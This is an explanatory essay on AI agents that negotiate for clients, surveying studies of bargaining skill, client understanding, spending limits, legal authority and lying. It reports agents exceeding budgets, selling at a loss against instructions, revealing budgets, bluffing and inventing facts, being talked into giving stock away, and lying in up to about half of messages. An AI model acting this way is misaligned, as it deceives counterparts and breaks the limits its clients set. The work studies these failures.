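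The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but doesn't account for what the chips are worth. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other models readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. The other players often refused, but the Bayesian agents lost only a turn when that happened.

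Each group in this experiment was either all people or all machines, so no person played against a machine. This makes the tie between people and GPT-4o hard to interpret. A group of generous agents loses very little through generosity, since what one gives away another receives, but a generous agent would lose a lot to a player who noticed and took advantage. GPT-5's results against the business students suggest that newer models are harder to exploit.

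### Opening high

Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran a much larger tournament among models alone. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3 haggled over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew the product's past prices and its own reservation price but not its counterpart's. For a third of the products, there was no price that both sides could accept.

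The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. They made binding offers through a separate command, so prices mentioned in conversation could not be mistaken for offers. Their instructions included expert advice on haggling and a strict rule against crossing their own price limit.

The table gives the share of the available surplus that each model won when a deal was possible, counting failed talks as zero.

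| Model | As seller | As buyer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 33% |

Sellers did better than buyers partly because they named the first price. o3 exploited this advantage far more than the other models did, opening at about three times its minimum on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly, giving up about 55 percent of the remaining distance to its minimum in each round. In the machine sale, where the seller's minimum is 60, that would mean asking for 182, then 115, then 85. A seller that opened at 120 and conceded at the same rate would ask for 87 and then 72. By the third offer, the first seller is still asking for more than half of the surplus, while the second is asking for less than a third.

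Although o3 opened with very high prices as a seller, it closed 96 percent of the possible deals in that role and 98 percent as a buyer, the highest rate in each. Bergemann and colleagues explain this as price discrimination, which means charging each customer according to what that customer will pay. A very high opening price leaves the seller room to come down, and the seller can judge from the buyer's replies how far it needs to go. It can then lower the price enough to keep a stubborn buyer from leaving, while charging a more compliant one nearly its maximum. In completed deals, o3 took 88 percent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68 percent against a copy of itself.

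Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, giving up about two-thirds of its remaining room in each round, and its talks were the shortest. It won only 24 percent of the surplus in the deals it made. Despite conceding so quickly, it also made the fewest deals, 86 percent of those possible. It did somewhat better on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wider and mistakes mattered less.

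The tournament doesn't show whether o3 won because it opened high, because the five models differ in many ways and o3 may be better at several things. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro took almost as much per deal as o3 (73 percent against 77 percent) with an ordinary opening and slow concessions, though it closed the fewest deals of any seller. A cleaner test would have the same model open at different prices against the same buyers.

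When no deal was worth making, the models usually walked away. Buyers almost never overpaid, and sellers sold at a loss in 0 to 2.3 percent of these cases on average, depending on the model. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent, even though both had explicit instructions never to do so. An agent's error rate against ordinary counterparts may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform against a strong one, which it is likely to face in high-stakes bargaining.

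### How far from the best possible play

Game theory offers a stricter standard than beating other models, which might all play badly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a supply contract in which only the buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low. The two sides negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Theorists have worked out a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for this problem, which is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone, given what each can infer from the other's moves. In equilibrium the parties settle in the first or second round, after 1.25 rounds on average, because the offers and replies quickly reveal to the seller whether demand will be high or low.

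Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the strongest of which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main set of tests, the models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and obtained 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took almost three rounds on average, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a party that settles in the third round keeps only 81 percent of its profit. Delay reduced the surplus by 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on how patient the parties were. Including losses from poor or failed agreements, the total shortfall was 25 to 39 points.

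How much delay matters in practice depends on how much is lost with each extra round, which may be almost nothing unless a person has to approve each step. Liang and Xu therefore treat the figures discounted for delay as a stress test. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and used them to find better contracts. They obtained 98.9 percent of the surplus before any penalty for delay, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest.

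The weakest models also made more dangerous mistakes, accepting contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 percent of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 percent, and the strongest never did. When the profit can be calculated, as in a supply contract, a simple program can prevent these losses by checking the contract before anyone signs it, but no program can do the same for a border settlement.

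A more capable model doesn't guarantee a larger share. More capable models did win larger shares in Project Deal, and Liang and Xu found a similar but smaller effect when GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other. The pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max was excellent at finding efficient contracts, but as a seller against the best models from OpenAI and Google it kept only 27 percent of the surplus. Results also varied by company when models bargained with copies of themselves, with the buyer's share averaging 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. As far as is known, nobody designed these tendencies, but a firm that chooses a supplier of AI models may also be choosing a bargaining style.

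Patience affected the split most, as Rubinstein's theory would predict. The discount factors that the researchers wrote into the agents' instructions accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in shares. Liang and Xu point out that a client can freely choose its agent's discount factor. A firm that badly needs a contract could tell its agent to bargain as though it had all year. In the experiment, though, both agents knew both discount factors and had no reason to doubt them. A real counterpart would have to be convinced that the agent was patient, and that would soon become difficult if every firm told its agent to act that way.

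Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested newer models against a simulated counterpart that bargained over price according to fixed rules. The models couldn't see the rules, but the researchers used them to calculate the optimal strategy. Each of the 13 models went through the same 1,800 negotiations. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, earned 22 percent of what the optimal strategy would have earned. A mechanical strategy that gave up 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer earned 43 percent.

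The other 12 models earned between 57 and 77 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 73 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70 percent and GPT-5.5 67 percent, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76 percent. Nearly all of these models closed well over 95 percent of the possible deals, so their shortfall came from accepting worse prices than they could have had. When no price suited both sides, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so in fewer than one case in 500. The optimal strategy has an unfair advantage because it knows the odds that govern its counterpart's behaviour. A skilled person would also earn less than it does, so 73 percent is not necessarily a poor score.

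### Knowing what the other side wants

Skilled negotiators find out what the other side cares about and demand concessions in exchange for it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do both. Copies of Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some of the negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

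The researchers read the reasoning that each model wrote before making an offer and found that agents with the list identified their counterpart's main priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers with the list tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return, as if the seller of the used machine learned that fast delivery was worth 25 to the buyer and then included it for free. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is a perfect result, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 when the seller had the list, while the seller's own score fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough that it might be chance, but the list should have brought the seller a gain, and it didn't. Buyers who had the list gained only 0.02.

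The researchers tried to fix this by making agents write down, before each offer, something they would give and something they wanted in return. Individual offers became tidier, but the final deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. One agent's sensible package often clashed with the other's. The experiment with the lists gave similar results with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

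Cosentino and colleagues also found that the first price mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring, and people are prone to it too. It may help explain why o3's high openings worked so well in the Yale tournament. If so, part of o3's success came from a weakness in its opponents, and the tactic might earn less against an agent that ignored the opening price.

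Newer models still have trouble with this kind of information. In some of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, the counterpart's messages contained truthful hints about whether its mood was conciliatory or aggressive. All 13 models earned slightly less when the hints were there. They conceded too much in response to warm words and bargained worse under pressure. The researchers then gave models the exact probabilities of the counterpart having each possible limit, mood and degree of urgency. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 percent of the gap between its results and the optimal strategy's. The gap disappeared when they told it the counterpart's actual limit, mood and urgency, which negotiators can usually only estimate.

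People may have an advantage over language models in bargaining. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues found that people adjusted their offers to the strength of their position, while the four models tested started from an extreme and aimed for a fixed point regardless of leverage. They also reported that more capable models did not bargain better. The tests from 2026 contradict that second finding, since the weakest models did much worse than the strongest, although the ranking among the strong models is far less orderly.

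### Training a model to bargain

The models discussed so far were all general-purpose systems, not trained specifically to haggle. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which is poor preparation for a negotiation. Specialised training can make them much better at bargaining, because a price negotiation has a clear score that can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned higher rewards.

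Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest rival model had a trillion. In training, the model bought Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself. Its reward was the share of the surplus it captured, or zero if no deal was made. It lost points for buying above its budget and received the worst possible score, −1, for even offering more than its budget.

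The buyer model's behaviour went through four phases. It first learned to open with very low offers, because lower prices earned higher rewards. It then pushed for prices that were too low, and for a while sellers kept refusing and talks dragged on without a deal. Next it raised its opening offers a little and began to close deals again. Finally, it lowered them once more but kept the sellers talking, and it continued to close about 90 percent of the possible deals.

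In one example, the model had a budget of $56 to buy a beauty product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and offered its entire budget on the second turn. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, said it could go no higher, and got the product for $30. That claim was false because it could have offered another $26, so at least some of what the researchers call persuasion was bluffing.

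On products it had not seen before, the trained model scored 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4, the best of the untrained models. It also outscored GPT-5.4 against difficult sellers, by 0.50 to 0.13 when the seller insulted and threatened the buyer and by 0.70 to 0.38 when the seller begged for a higher price.

These sellers all ran on the same kind of model that the buyer had trained against, so it might only have learned to exploit one weak opponent. The researchers therefore had it buy from GPT-5.4, which it had never met. It closed 75 percent of the possible deals and won 0.41 of the surplus, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 percent and won 0.18. The paper gives 0.41 both as the average over all negotiations and as the average over completed deals, which cannot both be right when a quarter of the talks failed. Even if 0.41 covers only completed deals, the trained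 model won about 0.31 per negotiation, compared with about 0.17 for GPT-5.4. Much of its skill carried over to a stronger opponent, although more talks failed.

Bergemann and colleagues had less success with training. They first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. The models learned to hold out for better terms. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 percent. But the larger model held out for so much as a seller that it closed only 49 percent of the possible deals, down from 97 percent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, and this reversed almost all of these changes. The larger model went back to closing 99 percent of deals, and the smaller one's share as a buyer fell to 20 percent, slightly below where it had started.

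After imitation training, the smaller model had almost stopped selling at a loss when no good deal was possible. After reinforcement learning, it sold at a loss in 4 percent of these cases against GPT-4.1 and in 6.5 percent against o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not trained with. The researchers blame the reward. The model was rewarded for a profitable deal but received nothing for either walking away or losing money, so training pushed it towards closing deals and did not teach it that a bad deal was worse than none.

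This explains the bad deals well, but I̶t does not fully explain the worse terms.

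## Whether the agent serves its client

A model that bargains well can still serve its client badly. It may misjudge what the client wants, go beyond the limits the client set, or agree to a poor deal that the client takes for a good one. Better models reduce all three problems, but a client who can't recognise a poor deal has no reason to look for a better model.

### What the client wants

An AI agent may have only five minutes to learn what its client wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much an agent can learn in that time. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then bargained online with the other agents for a book its client would enjoy.

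To check how well the agents understood their clients, Anthropic had each person rank ten books and compared the result with the agent's ranking. The two agreed on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while random guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is closer to chance than to full agreement. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their clients.

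Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Upgrading from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus made six times as much difference. However, according to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), the scores relied on Claude's ranking of the books. The better model therefore got more of what the agent estimated its client wanted, which may not be what the client actually wanted.

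More time with the client doesn't always solve the problem, because a model also has tendencies from its training. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, who spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude-based agent how he thought about risk, then let it trade with $100,000 of simulated money. It kept drifting towards large, safe companies, and he had to push it repeatedly towards the riskier trades he preferred. The article attributes this to the amount of conventional financial advice in the model's training data. A negotiating agent with a similar preference for safety might settle early for a middling price. Its client would find this harder to notice than Nesler did, because the client would see only the price, while Nesler could see what his agent was buying.

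Telling an agent to be tough may not help much either. In Project Deal, the market for personal belongings described earlier, some participants asked for friendly agents and others for agents that would make very low opening offers. Anthropic found that aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had chosen. The remaining gain was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck at its client's request. Clients may therefore get the tone they asked for without getting a better deal.

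### Keeping to the limits

Pei's low opinion of AI negotiators comes partly from experiments on consumer purchases that he and his colleagues reported in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba haggled over 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. The instructions barred sellers from going below the wholesale cost and buyers from exceeding their budgets, which ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the only correct result was no deal.

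Skill at bargaining did not guarantee that a model would keep to its budget. o3 was the best haggler in the study, but it overspent in almost 3 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model overspent in 12 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6 percent. Stanford HAI gives the example of a client who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone listed at $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and paid $900.

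Buyers with large budgets never exceeded them, but some still wasted their clients' money. They had been instructed not to reveal the budget unless necessary, yet many did so as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price without objecting. Even when buyers didn't overpay, they tended to accept any price within budget. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points lower with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap arises because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a big discount.

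A client might respond by giving the agent a false limit. The buyer who would pay 100 for the used machine could tell the agent to stop at 85. This might make the agent bargain harder, but if the seller's minimum were 90, the agent would walk away from a deal both sides would have accepted.

Weaker agents also lost money to stronger ones without breaking any limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared evenly matched pairs of agents with mismatched pairs, using 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 percent more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14 percent less, and the worst result came from GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. The researchers call the sellers' loss a loss of profit, but the percentages are for the fall in the average sale price. Profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because the goods cost the seller the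 same either way.

Newer models were much better at respecting a price limit in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but people can be more inventive than a simulated counterpart. When Claude ran a small shop in Project Vend, Anthropic found that newer models, revised instructions and new tools made the shop much better at business with customers who acted in good faith. Not all customers do, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

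### Recognising a bad deal

Suppose an agent sells the used machine for 70 when the seller would have accepted 60. The seller is pleased to be 10 better off, and has no sign that a better agent might have got 85 unless they find out that the buyer would have paid 100.

Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025, shows how this can happen. In two of its four markets, each of the 69 participants had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

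Participants later compared their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. With so few people, that difference could be chance or a real preference that the experiment was too small to confirm. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that clients can't tell a good agent from a bad one. But these participants could see how the same market had turned out with different agents, which most clients won't be able to do, and they still gave both models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings.

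Customers normally leave when service is poor, but they may stay if they mistake it for good service. In Project Deal, 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs. Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School thinks AI could help people who could never afford a professional negotiator. Vaccaro also warns that the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Many of the people who lose out in that case may never know that they did.

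### Taking the money out of the agent's hands

The most reliable protection against overspending is a limit that the model cannot change. An ordinary program can control the payment and block anything above $500, whatever the agent has agreed to. Persuasion has no effect on the program because it only compares two numbers. The same program could stop a shop's agent from selling below cost.

A limit like this would have prevented the $900 phone purchase, but not the purchase of a second snowboard by an employee's agent in Project Deal, since that deal was within budget. It also wouldn't help a client whose agent paid $495 for a phone the seller would have sold for $400, or accepted a low-priced contract with a ruinous liability clause. The program also has to control promises as well as payments. If an agent agrees in writing to pay $900 and the program then blocks the payment, the seller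 may demand the money anyway.

### Asking a person to approve the terms

A person who reads the terms before they become binding can catch mistakes that a spending limit would not prevent. The owner of the snowboard would have spotted the problem immediately. A disappointing price is harder to catch. Participants in Project Deal rated the weaker model's deals as fair, so they would probably have approved them.

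Expertise may protect people less than one would expect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In the trial behind it, described in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts carry out a statistical study with an AI agent and recommend a policy. According to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts worked with Claude Opus 4.8 for about an hour and had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it.

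The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when 50 percent would have meant no influence. Opposition from the agent also made analysts much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

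Both options were reasonable, so the analysts may have lost nothing by going along with the agent, and the trial doesn't show that they would have approved something clearly bad. But negotiations involve many choices between reasonable options, such as which concession to offer first or whether to hold out for another week, and together these can determine who gets most of the surplus. An agent with a slight preference for quick agreement could persuade its client on each choice with honest arguments and still leave the client with a poor deal.

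People also have limited time to review agents' work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. A firm that had to approve thousands of small contracts would either lose much of the benefit of automation or start approving them without reading them.

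### Signed mandates and negotiating norms

In October 2026, the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. The details come from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit, the company is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose clients have conflicting interests, and wants to know how lawyers fight for a client while still respecting a fair outcome. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how wary it can be of other agents without becoming too suspicious to deal with them.

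The client could sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. The counterpart could then check what the agent may agree to. But a document with a limit of 100 would reveal the buyer's reservation price. To avoid this, the client could put only the type of purchase in the document and keep the price limit in a private program. The counterpart would then know that the agent may buy a machine, but not whether it may pay 95.

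An agent's norms of fairness could conflict with its loyalty to its client. NDTV Profit reports that in Project Swap, the more cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their client liked less so that everybody could have one. Few people would mind that in an office book swap, but a job applicant would have more reason to object if an agent gave up part of their salary to be fair to the employer. If one AI developer's model represented both the applicant and the employer, that developer's idea of fairness could influence the salary more than either client's instructions. Clients should at least know about such a norm before they hire the agent.

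Human professionals who act for clients face stricter rules than AI agents do. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their customers. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Such a test would be useful, but someone would have to set the pass mark, and agreement on 61 percent of pairs, which may be enough for swapping books, would satisfy few people selling a house.

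### Who has to keep an agent's promise

Suppose the $900 phone purchase leads to a dispute. The seller has a written acceptance, and the buyer can prove that the agent was supposed to stop at $500. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* explains that in most jurisdictions the outcome will depend on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. A court would have to decide whether the client had authorised that specific deal. In Project Deal, it is debatable whether a short interview authorised the purchase of the second snowboard.

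If a human representative breaks private instructions, the counterpart can often still hold the client to the deal, as long as the client made the representative appear to have authority. It is less clear how this applies to software. Loupia notes that French law treats a mandate as something one person gives to another, and an AI is not a person.

Who bears the risk depends on when an agent's promises bind its client. If clients always had to honour those promises, they would bear the losses whenever the agent made a mistake or was tricked. If they could cancel whenever an agent exceeded its instructions, no seller could rely on an agent's acceptance, and a buyer who regretted a purchase could blame the software. A signed mandate would help because the seller could check the agent's authority before relying on its acceptance.

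Legal IT Insider also asks who should pay when a deal causes a loss because of a bad price, a detail the agent invented or instructions the counterpart hid in a message. It could be the firm that deployed the agent, the company that built the model or the person who wrote the instructions. In one Project Deal conversation, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog mentioned moving into a new home, which Anthropic says the agent made up. This did no harm, but an invented detail about a car's accident history could cost someone a lot of money.

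Even a clear rule needs someone to apply it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents strictly, but that nobody will have the power to settle disputes between agents from different platforms.

### Why supplier contracts are easier

Walmart began its work with Pactum on what Fortune (2021) calls the "long tail" of suppliers, whose contracts are each too small to deserve much attention but together are worth a great deal. Procurement Magazine reported in July 2026 that Walmart now uses Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts.

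Pactum studies what Walmart wants in more depth than a short chat would allow. According to Chain Store Age, Pactum's analysts begin each project by mapping the client's "value function", which states how much each possible term is worth. For example, if having money for an extra year is worth 6 percent to a retailer, paying a supplier 30 days later is worth about 0.5 percent of the price. The software can then treat that delay as equal to a discount of the same size. Mapping the value function takes effort, but the retailer can use it in thousands of negotiations.

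Walmart's negotiating software can offer only terms that the company has approved. A manager might not be able to tell whether one supplier would have given a bigger discount, but the company can compare many similar contracts and change its approach if the results are poor. A single bad contract also costs Walmart little.

Pactum says it helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and save an average of 3 percent, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. In 2021, its co-founder told Fortune that a large customer such as Walmart gained 2.8 to 6.8 percent in profitability on each deal. The earlier trial with 89 suppliers saved 1.5 percent, so the higher figures may reflect better software, different contracts or Pactum's optimism about its own product. Fox Business also reports that about 75 percent of suppliers preferred the chatbot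 to a human negotiator. That is encouraging, but given the results of Project Deal, it does not prove that they got good terms.

In many of these cases, the alternative to the software is no negotiation at all. According to an interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) that is very favourable to Pactum, companies don't negotiate with most of their suppliers because they lack the staff. Even a mediocre agent can be useful there. But strategic suppliers and major contracts still require human judgement, according to the same interview.

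### When the deal cannot be undone

For a peace treaty or the sale of a company, the most useful technical limit is to give the agent no power to sign. Software can enforce that as easily as a spending limit, and governments already work this way when diplomats negotiate a treaty that others must ratify. This limit may become harder to insist on as negotiations speed up. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that already transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. If a rival's AI can commit in seconds, a government may feel pressure to let its own AI do the same.

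Numerical limits offer less protection in these cases. A program can reject a price above 100, but it cannot add up the value of a border, a prisoner exchange and a security guarantee until somebody decides what each is worth. Pactum's analysts can ask a retailer what a month's delay in payment is worth, but a government's ministers may disagree about the value of a province, or may not know it until they see a concrete offer.

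Human approval becomes easier in one respect, because hundreds of people can read a single treaty, but they may all rely on the same agent's account of what the other side would accept. A government could keep a full record of the offers its agent rejected, ask people who took no part in the talks to review the terms, and have a model from another developer argue against the deal. These precautions seem sensible, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. The trial with the analysts suggests that asking reviewers to form an opinion first won't be enough, since many may change it once they hear the agent's case.

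Legal responsibility also protects the client much less when the stakes are high. A court can order a company to refund an overpriced phone, but no AI company could compensate a country for a lost war. A signed mandate can't undo the effects of a bad agreement either, though it might still prevent confusion about who authorised what.

Certification is also less informative, because an agent could pass a thousand simulated peace talks and still fail in real ones if the simulated opponents were too honest or predictable. A cautious client could instead ask for an agreement in stages, with small concessions first and a right to withdraw if the other side doesn't respond as promised. That would limit the damage from a misjudgement, unless the first step is irreversible.

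## Lying, manipulation and collusion between agents

When the buyer's agent tells the seller of the used machine that another one is on sale for 70, the seller has to decide how much to believe.

### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call statements like this cheap talk. The speaker gives up nothing by making them, they commit nobody to anything, and the listener can't check them before deciding. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that a rational listener can learn something from cheap talk when the two sides' interests are close, and learns less as those interests move apart.

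Suppose a supplier's agent knows how many spare parts a factory will need next year. The factory knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. It wants to order exactly what it needs, while the supplier wants it to order 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual order and the order it wants. If the factory believed any number it heard, the agent would always add 10 to the true number. The factory would learn to subtract 10, the agent would then add more, and soon the factory could learn nothing from exact numbers.

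A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the agent reports "few" when the need is below 30 and "many" when it is above. The factory then orders the middle of the range, which is 15 after "few" and 65 after "many". If the true need is 20, the supplier would like an order of 30. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so the agent does better by truthfully reporting "few". The cutoff is 30 because a supplier who knows the need is exactly 30 wants an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

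If the supplier wanted only 2 extra parts, the agent could credibly distinguish five levels of need. If the supplier wanted 25 or more extra, the factory would learn nothing from what the agent said.

When a buyer and seller haggle only over price, their interests are almost directly opposed. If saying "I can't go above 70" lowered the price, every buyer would say it, including one who would pay 100, so a sensible seller learns almost nothing from it. When the parties also discuss delivery dates, their interests partly coincide, and each has some reason to tell the other what it needs.

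Repeated dealing can make honesty worthwhile even when interests are far apart. Suppose a false claim would gain the seller 10 today, and being believed is worth 3 on each later deal. If each deal counts for 0.9 as much as the one before it, future trust is worth 27 today. A lie certain to be discovered would lose the seller more than it gained. But if the chance of discovery were only one in four, the expected loss would be less than 7, and the seller would gain by lying. The calculation also assumes that the victim can recognise the same agent next time, or warn others about it, and that the agent can't escape its reputation by changing its name.

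### Keeping a secret and telling a lie

The buyer's agent can keep its limit of 100 secret without lying by declining to name a limit, offering 70 and waiting. Human negotiators accept this kind of concealment and expect it of one another. Telling the seller that its limit is 75 would be different, because that is a false statement.

Some human professions tolerate lying about the terms a party would accept. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but according to a comment on the rules, statements about what settlement a party would accept are by convention not ordinarily treated as statements of material fact.

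PieArena (Zhu et al.), a benchmark that tests AI negotiators on business-school cases, counts a message as a lie if it presents something false as a concrete fact. Examples include inventing a boss who refuses to approve the deal, misstating one's own limit or alternatives, and citing a rule that doesn't exist. Extreme offers and vague remarks that the budget is tight don't count as lies.

Some of these lies harm the other side less than others. A seller who assumes that every buyer understates their limit loses little by ignoring what buyers say about it. But a buyer who can't trust a seller's claim that the machine passed its last inspection has to pay for another inspection or walk away.

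### How often models lie

Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with one another and used GPT-5 to count the lies. Without the extra planning software, Grok 4 told about 11 lies per 100 messages and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. The rate of lying also differed greatly by type of negotiation, as the table shows for eight of the models.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, several issues | Lies per 100 messages, price only |
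|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 3 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 47 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 24 |

Twelve of the 13 models, all except Gemini 3 Pro, lied more often when price was the only issue. The researchers point out that a negotiator who can discuss only price has to argue from costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. Under Crawford and Sobel's theory, a listener also has the least reason to believe anything in this situation.

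These counts are approximate. The team chose GPT-5 as the judge because, on 96 transcripts, its counts came closest to those of two human annotators (a correlation of 0.76). But the annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a panel of eight AI judges agreed rather weakly. The difference between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is probably real, but a difference of a few lies per 100 messages may not be.

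A model's lie rate also depends on the software it runs with. With the planning software, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 27 to 19 per 100 messages, while GPT-4.1's rose from 33 to 46. So a counterpart who knows which model an agent uses still doesn't know how honest the agent will be.

Agents that lied more than their counterpart tended to get a larger share of the surplus. In 3,270 completed deals over several issues, a typical difference in lying between the two sides was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the surplus for the side that lied more, after controlling for which models took part. In the machine sale, where the surplus was 40, that would change the price by less than 1. The analysis excludes failed negotiations, so it misses any lie that lost the liar a deal. It also excludes price-only bargaining, where most models lied the most.

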